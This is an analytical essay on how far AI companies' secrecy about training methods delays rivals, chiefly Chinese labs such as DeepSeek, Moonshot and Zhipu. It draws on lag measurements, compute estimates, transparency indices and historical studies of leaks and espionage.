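In late January 2025 Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X and said it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of distillation that same week, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its originality. Most plausibly, DeepSeek worked out the central training method itself from published research and applied it to a base model whose web training data included some answers from competitors' models. Distillation may have helped with other parts of the training.

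### What an announcement gives away

Even if nothing leaked, DeepSeek knew in October 2024 that a language model could reach o1's results, which OpenAI's researchers had not known when they began.

Suppose a laboratory has ten possible approaches to a problem and needs a month to test each. It thinks there is an even chance that one of them works and an even chance that none does, so each has a 5 per cent chance at the start. After eight failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

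0.05 / (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 8 per cent

Most managers would have given the chips to another project by then. Now suppose a competitor has shown that one of the ten works. After eight failures, two are left, and the next attempt has a 50 per cent chance of working. The laboratory has learned nothing about the method itself, but it now has a good reason to continue.

An announcement usually narrows the search as well. If it rules out five of the ten approaches, the average number of attempts needed falls from 5.5 to 3. OpenAI did something like this when it said that it had used reinforcement learning and that longer thinking helped. Its published scores also let competitors tell whether they were getting close. Similarly, physicists said after Hiroshima that the atomic bomb's most important secret had been that it could be built.

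A company that leaves training details out of its papers still reveals what its product can do, because customers have to see that before they will pay for it. The company can only delay the announcement or say less about how the model works. Saying less in 2024 would have done OpenAI little harm and might have kept some competitors pursuing the wrong methods for longer.

The same reasoning suggests a limit to what R1 proves. Matching a known result is easier than reaching a new one, and a rival that waits for announcements will always start after the leader. More than once, DeepSeek has reproduced something it had already seen others do. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but gave little detail on how. That November DeepSeek released a model that it said reached the same standard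 on the same problems, and published the method, which included training a second model to find faults in proofs. DeepSeek's test was slightly easier, since by then the solutions were public and could have influenced the training.

A rival has sometimes been the first to publish a method. DeepSeek claims that V3 was the first demonstration of 8-bit training on an extremely large model, and it published that method before any leading American laboratory described doing the same. It is harder to say whether DeepSeek was the first to use such methods.

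### Amodei's cost curve

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that DeepSeek had done roughly what anyone following the field should have expected. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, he estimated that better methods and hardware were cutting the cost of training a model of given ability by about four times a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. V3 was also somewhat worse than Sonnet, by what he generously put at a factor of two in training cost. Multiplying the two factors gives

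4 × 2 = 8

so a company that merely kept up with the trend would have spent about an eighth as much on V3 as Anthropic had on Sonnet. He gave Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's". DeepSeek's figure for V3 was $5.6 million, so V3 would have beaten the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million. Amodei concluded that V3 was on the trend at best. He did credit DeepSeek with real innovations, particularly in attention memory and mixture of experts, but said that American companies would soon match its savings without copying it, because they were making the same progress themselves.

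If he is right, DeepSeek and the American laboratories were discovering similar things at about the same time, and DeepSeek kept pace even though the Americans withheld their methods. The admission is useful because he heads a company that withholds its own methods. But outsiders cannot check the numbers behind his argument. The fourfold rate was his guess, and an earlier paper by his team had estimated that better algorithms contributed only 1.68 times a year. At that rate, a model that was also a factor of two worse should have cost about 30 per cent as much to train, not an eighth, so V3 would look more impressive.

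Amodei also had reasons to play down V3. Nvidia's share price had just fallen about 17 per cent because investors thought DeepSeek had found a much cheaper way to build AI, and many people took DeepSeek's success as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei wrote the essay to defend those controls, and arguing that V3 was unremarkable helped him do so.

Even if Amodei's figures are correct, they are weak evidence of how DeepSeek stayed on the curve, because a laboratory can match a rival's efficiency by copying its methods, rediscovering them or finding different ones. Amodei took no position on distillation and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training for the sake of argument. His cost curve is therefore consistent with parallel discovery but cannot establish it. The detailed engineering in DeepSeek's papers is better evidence.

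Amodei thought R1 was less interesting than V3 because it essentially reproduced o1. He argued that companies were still spending so little on this kind of reinforcement learning that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model. He expected this period to end quickly as the leaders spent hundreds of millions. His explanation fits the cluster of reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 well, and it implies that o1's withheld method was unusually easy to rediscover.

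In *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether R1-Zero had already been obvious to the big laboratories or whether Amodei was deliberately underemphasising it. The commenter cited ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark and had called R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1". Outsiders could not answer the question because the laboratories had not published what they knew. If R1-Zero did surprise them, DeepSeek had given its American competitors a method for free.

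### Merton's multiples

Simultaneous discovery is common in science. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such "multiples" are the normal pattern and that discoveries by one person alone need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiples, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three, and two involved nine.

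Merton argued that a discovery becomes likely once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are interested in the problem. Language-model research in 2024 met these conditions. Several companies had strong base models, thousands of chips and the same papers on reinforcement learning, and all of them had just learned from o1 which approach to pursue.

He also thought that many discoveries that seem to have been made by one person would have been made independently by others if publication hadn't stopped them. A scientist who reads that somebody else has solved a problem usually drops it. Scientists don't have that reason to stop when the solution is unpublished. A company that displays a result and hides the method gives its competitors a strong incentive to keep looking for the method, and they may find a better one.

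A secret of this kind also has to survive every competitor, not only the most capable one. If m teams are looking for a method and each has a chance q of finding it in any month, the chance that at least one has found it after t months is

1 − (1 − q)^(mt)

If q is 10 per cent, a single team has about a 34 per cent chance of succeeding within four months. With five teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real teams are not independent, since they read the same papers and sometimes have friends in common. But one success can be enough for everyone if the successful team publishes. Sun told Scientific American that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee of the Nature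 paper, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". OpenAI's silence was supposed to delay the Chinese company's access to the method, but American academics learned how to train such a model from DeepSeek.

However, Merton's cases and DeepSeek's have the same bias, because both were chosen from discoveries known to have been made more than once. If OpenAI found a method in 2023 that nobody else has found since, outsiders would not know about it. Teams that tried to reproduce o1 and failed mostly published nothing. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that R1's method is the same as o1's, either. A rival would not care as long as the results were similar, but OpenAI's version could be more efficient in ways that have stayed secret.

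How long a secret lasts probably depends a lot on the cost of testing the idea. R1's method was cheap to try for a company that already had V3, and its rewards came from answers that a program could check. Even so, DeepSeek's early attempts on two small models did not meaningfully improve AIME results, and the method began to work only when its researchers moved to models with at least 32 billion parameters. A team limited to small models might have given up. Methods that show their value only in a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars would be much harder to rediscover, because a rival could afford only a few attempts.

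## How much time does secrecy buy?

A rival that steals, hires and experiments will probably learn most withheld methods eventually, so secrecy mainly delays it. The delay is the difference between when the rival learns a method and when it would have learned it from a published paper. This doesn't include the time its engineers need to get the method working and train a new model with it, because they would need just as long if they had read about it in a paper.

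### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that a secret can reach the rival by several independent routes, and that each route has a constant chance of delivering it in any month. If route i would take m_i months on average by itself, the average wait with every route open is

T = 1 / (1/m_1 + 1/m_2 + … + 1/m_n)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would take an average of 24 months to get a method through espionage, 18 through departing staff and 12 through its own research. The average wait until the first of these succeeds is then 5.5 months. Distillation is excluded because it copies a model's behaviour, not the method behind it.

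If the laboratory now shuts out every spy, the average wait rises only to 7.2 months, because employees can still take the secret elsewhere and the rival can still find it through its own research. If the laboratory also stops every employee from taking the secret elsewhere, the average wait reaches 12 months, and the rival's own research keeps it from going any higher. The actual wait can differ widely from these averages. With all three routes open, the secret has about a one in six chance of getting out within a month and a one in nine chance of lasting more than a year.

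A leading model depends on many methods. If the rival needs n of them, and each leaks independently at the same rate, the average wait for the last one is

T × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

By this estimate, a rival would take 16.2 months to learn all ten secrets. It would learn the first in about two and a half weeks and six or seven within six months, but the last few would take much longer. Secrecy therefore protects a recipe that works only as a whole much better than it protects a single trick.

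The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation. A senior researcher who changes jobs, or a thief who copies a folder, may take all ten secrets on the same day. In that case the average wait for the whole set is again 5.5 months. The rival may also find substitutes for the methods it lacks. The rates are not constant either. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave every competitor a better chance of finding the method, and a state that finds one route closed can put more effort into another. Nobody has measured the rates, but several organisations have measured the lag, which is easier to measure.

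### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index. For each day, Epoch finds the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and late May 2026. This rule favours open models, because one counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of simulated reruns of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score, the 2026 lag is six months, so the choice of rule affects the lag more than the change since 2025 does.

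Epoch AI used a stricter rule for Chinese models, counting two models as level only if their scores were within one point. It found an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so much of the difference between their seven-month lag and the three-month lag for open-weight models comes from the different rules. American open-weight models, mainly Meta's, also shortened the open-weight lag in the earlier years.

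Estimates of the lag depend on how it is measured. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points. It had passed GPT-5, which was eight months old, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old and scored 153.5. The lag is eight months if measured from the release of the American model it had beaten, and five if measured from when an American model first surpassed its score. The second measure grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, even if nobody's research has slowed down.

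The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of AI models' hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The best of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the strongest models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

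AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. But it could measure a closed model's lead only after an open model had caught up. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models released in April 2026, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had not matched them, so AISI could not yet measure the length of their lead.

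Later tests suggest that this lead lasted. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on known flaws in Chrome. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. A summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3.

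The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model i has ability θ_i and task j has difficulty δ_j, the chance of success is

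p_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(δ_j − θ_i))

CAISI estimated models' abilities and tasks' difficulties by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. When CAISI ran a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 91. But on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 60. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI is part of the Commerce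 Department, which also administers the export controls on chips and so has some interest in finding that China is behind. But CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results.

Models with equal scores are not necessarily equally useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, although it matched o1 on mathematics after four months, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that earn Anthropic its money. If this is right, Chinese open-weight models became commercially useful about a year and a half after they seemed to catch up.

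### Why the lag does not measure secrecy

All these numbers measure how far Chinese models lag while American companies withhold their methods. Secrecy's contribution is that lag minus the lag there would be if the Americans published everything. Nobody can observe the second lag, but it is unlikely to be negative, because a company that publishes a method along with the model that uses it has still built the model first. The whole measured lag is therefore a rough upper limit on the delay in overall capability that secrecy currently causes. On most figures for 2026, that limit is between four and eight months. It would be higher if the lag were counted from the day a capability first exists inside an American company, unless Chinese companies hold back their models for just as long.

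The shortage of chips could account for all of that. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho. Suppose that the leading companies use four times as much compute each year and that their methods become three times as efficient, so that their effective compute grows twelvefold. A rival that knew every method but had a tenth of the compute would then trail by

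ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

or about 11 months. The growth rates are only illustrative, but the result is longer than nearly all the lags measured in 2026. Chinese laboratories are evidently making up for some of their shortage of chips, which would be hard to do if they were also far behind in methods.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it in Epoch AI's data. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the training compute. This also suggests that American companies weren't keeping highly effective methods to themselves. If they had been, Moonshot should have needed more compute than OpenAI. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Epoch calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative and Kimi K2.5 may do worse on private tests. Distillation and ordinary progress in the intervening months could explain some of the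 difference in compute.

Ho's essay is the most careful attempt to separate these influences. He considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up through its own inventions, copied methods or distillation. He doubts that poorer companies invent faster, since research also takes compute and richer companies pay more for talent. Copying helps them, but richer companies can copy too, especially from rivals that publish. He thinks distillation helps the most, and guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. He admits that his evidence is limited.

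Ho also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If leaks gave them everything they needed, they could skip most of those experiments. The leaks may be incomplete, or a method may take a lot of testing even after someone has explained it. Secrecy is responsible for the extra compute only in the first case.

Two cases that involve no Chinese company show the effect of secrecy more clearly, because the shortage of chips does not complicate the comparison. Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier system, but it did not publish the full method until July 2021. In those seven months, a small team of academics who knew only the broad outline of the design built a system that scored about 80 on a standard measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. They published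 on the same day as DeepMind. The missing details kept them from matching AlphaFold 2, but they got most of the way without them. Ho has also heard, by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1 was announced.

Another test of secrecy's effect is whether the lag grew as companies disclosed less. It doesn't seem to have grown much, if at all. Open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results from a machine-learning benchmark. AISI's findings for 2025 and early 2026 show the cyber lag narrowing, though the October figure suggests the narrowing then stopped. American companies became much less open over the same years, which fits the critics' view that secrecy does little to hold China back. But Chinese companies were beginners at large language models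 in 2023 and have since gained money, staff and experience, which would have shortened the lag anyway. It might have shortened faster if American companies had stayed as open as they were.

In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that open sharing among Chinese laboratories lets them innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. A secret that one laboratory discovers or steals may therefore soon reach the others, as R1's training method did.

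In late 2026 the lag may have begun to grow again, for reasons that have little to do with unpublished methods. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in November, cites an estimate that the lag could reach nine months. The article attributes this to tighter American rules on Chinese companies renting chips elsewhere in Asia, which reportedly delayed Zhipu's releases, and to stronger defences against distillation. If the lag does grow, the effects of these two changes will be hard to separate because they arrived together.

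A better test would compare individual methods that American laboratories published with ones they withheld, matched for cost and difficulty, and record how long each took to appear in Chinese models. The difference between the two averages would roughly show how long secrecy delays rivals. Nobody seems to have done this, and the sample would leave out withheld methods that never leaked.

### Leaks in other industries

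*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (Mansfield, 1985) reports a survey of 100 American companies on how soon their rivals learned about their plans and inventions. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Their sources included suppliers, customers, conferences, staff who changed jobs, and products they took apart. At that speed, rivals could often learn of a three-year project before its halfway point.

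The companies in Mansfield's survey made products such as chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment, and many held patents, so they may have guarded their knowledge less closely than an AI laboratory does. But AI researchers can test an idea in days, and rivals can query an AI model, which they can't do with a chemical plant. A year is therefore probably nearer the upper end of how long an AI company could expect to keep a method secret once it is in use. Mansfield relied on what managers knew or suspected, so the survey would tend to miss thefts that nobody noticed.

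A rival can also know how something works without being able to make it. In an earlier study of 48 products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitators typically spent about 65 per cent as much as the original developers and took about 70 per cent as long. If the same is roughly true of AI, a rival that learns a method on the day of a model's release would still have a good deal of work to do, even if the method were published.

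*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, 2020) studies state espionage directly. It uses the surviving part of a database in which East Germany's foreign intelligence service recorded the information its informants supplied. The paper counts the technical reports that reached each branch of East German industry between 1970 and 1989, and compares these counts with changes in the productivity gap between the same branches in East and West Germany. It measures *total factor productivity*, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

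The gap narrowed more in the branches that received more stolen information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without the spying. A few valuable reports accounted for most of the benefit, and the branches already closest to West German standards gained the most. The spies may have concentrated on industries that the government was favouring in other ways, but the result remained when they controlled for several other channels through which technology could have arrived.

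Both sides of the AI dispute can use this study. East Germany benefited from stolen know-how, and Chinese AI laboratories could probably make better use of it because they are much closer to the leaders than East German factories were. If a few stolen items produce most of the benefit, a laboratory might get most of the protection it needs by guarding a few secrets well. But East Germany was still far behind West Germany after two decades of extensive spying. Western export controls on advanced technology and the failings of a planned economy held it back more than a lack of know-how did. China's AI companies also face export controls, but on the whole they don't face the failings of a planned economy.

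### What a delay is worth

Methods improve every year, so a company with old methods needs more compute to get the same result. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a rival whose methods are t months out of date needs

g^(t/12)

times as much compute as the leader. Ho and several colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold gain each year. Amodei guessed four. Sixfold would be fast by either standard.

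| Delay | Compute advantage at threefold yearly gains | At fourfold | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 24 months | 9 times | 16 times | 36 times |

A 1.7-fold advantage would be valuable to a company spending $1 billion on a training run, but it is much smaller than the tenfold advantage in compute that the leading American companies already have over some Chinese ones. The table also assumes that the rival gets nothing from the past t months of research, whereas in practice it will have picked up some of the new methods early and others late.

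The delay model gives an estimate of what security is worth. The average delay for each secret matters more here than the 16 months needed to collect all ten, because a rival can usually benefit from each method as it arrives. At threefold yearly gains, the average delay of 5.5 months gives the leader an advantage of about 1.66 times. Shutting out spies entirely raises the delay to 7.2 months and the advantage to 1.93 times, equivalent to 16 per cent more compute. The result depends on the invented rates, but it suggests a way to compare spending on security with spending on chips. The gain from shutting out spies would be much larger if they were the fastest route for secrets to reach a rival.

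Aschenbrenner forecast that secrecy would give a tenfold or hundredfold advantage. He assumed that efficiency improved by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage takes two years of complete secrecy and a hundredfold advantage takes four. The measured lags are all much shorter. He could reply that they come from laboratories that leak, and that he wanted to stop the leaks. But better security would not stop Chinese researchers from finding the methods themselves. His estimate therefore requires that this would take them years, and in the case of o1 it took months.

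The yearly rate may be misleading. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others might explain another factor of ten at most. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network with the Transformer, whose benefits grow with compute.

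If the study is right, the largest gain of the period came from the Transformer, which Google published, and most of the smaller tricks added rather little. A typical withheld method may therefore be worth less than a threefold yearly rate suggests. A rival with few chips would also gain less from a method whose benefits grow with scale, so hiding it from that rival would achieve less. But if a laboratory is now hiding something as important as the Transformer, the secret would be worth more, because the advantage would grow with every larger training run. The study covers work only up to 2023 and mostly concerns the first stage of training, so it offers little evidence about reinforcement learning, where many of the more recent secrets probably lie.

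### Do months matter more when progress is fast?

Some people who accept these figures still think secrecy is worthwhile, because a few months could be decisive if AI systems take over much of the research. If efficiency improved a hundredfold in a year, a rival six months behind would need ten times the leader's compute to match its results, and a rival three months behind would need more than three times.

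Faster AI research makes secrecy more valuable only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals do. If research becomes k times faster everywhere, each month of secrecy is more valuable, but rivals rediscover the secret k times sooner, so the two changes cancel out. The leader could pull ahead by keeping its best research model to itself, because rivals' own models would speed up their research less. In April 2026 Ho thought this effect was still modest, but he expects it to widen the gap in the next few years. Spying and hiring would not necessarily speed up either, because people take as long as ever to change jobs. Secrecy about methods could then matter more than it does now, but a good part of the advantage would come from withholding access to the model.

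A delay can also help defenders, even if it doesn't win a race. AISI treats the lag in hacking ability as time for them to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skills and no safeguards. That time runs out quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. A few extra months would let organisations repair more of their software, whether the delay came from secrecy, a chip shortage or a decision not to release the weights.

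In a September 2026 essay, Amodei gave another reason to value a lead. He argued that democracies should keep their lead over China as large as possible because they can slow down their AI development only by as much as they are ahead. Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a longer lead would persuade anyone to slow down. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If the required lead is always larger than the present one, secrecy can keep adding months to the lead without making anyone willing to slow down. A government that did want to use its lead to slow down would also have to know how long the lead was, which depends on what the rival's best models can do, including unreleased ones.

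## Whom does withholding keep in the dark?

A few months' delay matters to a laboratory in Beijing, but an academic may never learn a withheld method if they cannot steal it, hire someone who knows it or afford to rediscover it. Critics therefore say that secrecy hurts the public most. But "the public" covers people in very different positions, including some officials who can legally compel a company to answer, which a foreign rival cannot do. The table gives rough judgements, based on the cases described so far, of which routes to training details each audience can use.

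| Audience | Theft | Hiring | Querying | Own research | Legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival great powers | Strong | Good, through their companies | Good, despite bans | Strong, but short of chips | None abroad |
| Large competitors | Illegal and risky | Strong | Good, within limits | Strong | Only by suing |
| Smaller states | Varies widely | Good only for rich ones | Good | Weak without chips | Weak alone |
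| Criminal groups | Some skill at hacking | Bribes at most | Good, often with stolen accounts | Very weak | None |
| Academics | None | Weak, since laboratories pay more | Good, within the terms of service | Mostly small models | None |
| Journalists | None | None, but former staff may talk | Good | None | Court records and share prospectuses |
| Regulators | None | Weak | Good | Weak | Strong where a statute exists |
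| The developer's own government | Barred by law | Weak | Good, sometimes before release | Moderate | Strong in principle, little used |

Of the routes to learning how a model was trained, querying the model matters least, because nearly everyone can do it and the answers reveal very little. A great power or a large competitor still has at least two other good routes. Academics and journalists have to rely on gossip, legal filings and whatever former staff will tell them. Regulators have one strong route, but only where legislators have created it.

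### What companies stopped publishing

The best measure of what outsiders have lost is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford and other universities check companies against 100 items that a developer could disclose. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in the latest edition, of December 2025. That total includes many items that have little to do with training, such as rules for users, so the scores on separate subjects are more useful here. These are the percentages of items disclosed, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*:

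| Subject | Average of 13 companies | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 26 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 44 |
| How the company acquired its data | 31 | 8 | 25 | 33 | 17 |
| Properties of the data | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Risks | 32 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Safeguards in the model | 37 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 20 |

Even the low average for compute overstates how open the industry is, because IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, both scored 100 per cent. The other 11 companies averaged 12 per cent. The companies whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it. An American reader can learn more about how DeepSeek trained R1 than about how OpenAI trained o3, its flagship model in the index, but much less about R1's risks than about o3's.

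The fall in the average score probably overstates the decline in disclosure. The researchers added 55 new items in 2025 and made several others stricter. Fewer companies also cooperated. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of those approached agreed to write their own reports, compared with 74 per cent a year earlier. The researchers had to search public sources for information on six of the 13 companies they scored, including Anthropic. A company that used to reveal some facts only when the researchers asked could therefore lose points without withdrawing anything.

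Some companies are clearly disclosing less, though, or disclosing it late. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its flagship model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but gave no such figure in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Stanford University (2025) noted that Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

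The index's researchers point out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from disclosing what they trained on, which is a reason for secrecy that has nothing to do with China. Authors who sued Anthropic learned through the court case that it had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. The case is an unusually clear example of outsiders using a withheld training detail. A Chinese competitor would have gained little from the same information, since it could already download the same books.

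### Estimating compute from outside

Outsiders have probably worked harder to reconstruct training compute than any other withheld detail. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the methods behind the institute's public database. The most direct one multiplies the number of chips, N, by the training time in seconds, t, the chip's top speed in operations per second, F, and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, u:

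C = N × t × F × u

Engineers call u the utilisation. It is typically 30 to 50 per cent in a large training run, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days' work for a single Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 can do up to 125 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Epoch assumed that OpenAI had used such numbers, and put utilisation at 30 per cent. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is

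2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

When Epoch has to assume only the utilisation, it is 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies within a factor of three of its estimate. For ImageGPT, that would mean between 2.7 × 10^21 and 2.4 × 10^22. The assumption about number format adds some doubt. For another model, whose developers had not reported the format, Epoch estimated that the format alone could change the result fourfold.

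If a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of training text, outsiders can count the operations without knowing anything about the chips. For a language model the usual rule is six operations per parameter per token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

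Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do this calculation for their current models, because the companies publish neither number. For GPT-4, Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. It labels that estimate "speculative", meaning the true figure could be 31 times higher or lower. For an estimate of 10^25 FLOP, that range would run from about half the compute that AI21 disclosed in 2024 to more than half that of the largest training run Epoch knows of.

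Epoch can also estimate a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. The estimate will be too high if the developer has better methods and needed less compute to get the same score. The method also depends on other companies disclosing their compute. As fewer do so, Epoch has to compare new closed models with older or less similar ones.

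In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run by September 2026 would have been over 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth slowed sharply or somebody trained a much larger model without outsiders being able to tell. Slower growth is quite possible. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* says that compute had been growing more slowly than one might have expected, and offers only a "best guess" that future GPT models would use more.

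A company's total computing power is easier to estimate than the compute behind one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates OpenAI's capacity at the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. About half of the 2025 capacity went to research and training. An H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, so a single 90-day run using all of that half at 40 per cent utilisation would have taken about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. That is an upper limit. The actual figure could be far lower, since Epoch AI found that final training runs took up only a minority of research compute at all three companies for which it had figures.

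Two of those companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, had disclosed their research spending to sell shares to the public. Because they also publish most of their models, Epoch could estimate what share of the money went to final training runs. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October 2026, is less helpful. It shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. But Anthropic does not disclose what share of its computing each type of chip provides, or how it divides its computing between training and other work. It also blacked out the total of its future computing commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*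 (2026).

Investors still learned more from the prospectus than the public could before. Epoch AI had to base its earlier breakdown of Anthropic's spending on company projections reported by The Information, a technology news site. Journalists have been fairly good at finding out how much AI companies spend, but those figures do not show what it took to train a particular model.

### Criminals and poorer states

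Secrecy may keep information not only from the public but also from actors weaker than China. A criminal gang would struggle to place an engineer at Google, and a poor state cannot match an OpenAI researcher's salary. A method that reaches Beijing in six months might not reach them for years. Secrecy could then protect people from such groups even if it never stopped a great power.

Most of these groups, however, could do little with the details because they have too few chips. In *Old/New*, Poleg uses Epoch's estimates to show that the United States and China now account for nearly all the known compute spent on training frontier models. The data cover only notable models whose compute Epoch has been able to estimate, so they would miss a secret programme. They also don't show who else could train such models. A successful ransomware gang might be able to pay for a final training run like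 V3's, but it would also need the engineers and the earlier experiments.

These groups are also better off downloading a model than training one. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. A gang that runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips doesn't need to know how Anthropic trained Claude. Until open models catch up, developers can keep their most capable hacking models from criminals by guarding the weights and monitoring customers. Publishing a model's size or training compute would not undo either protection.

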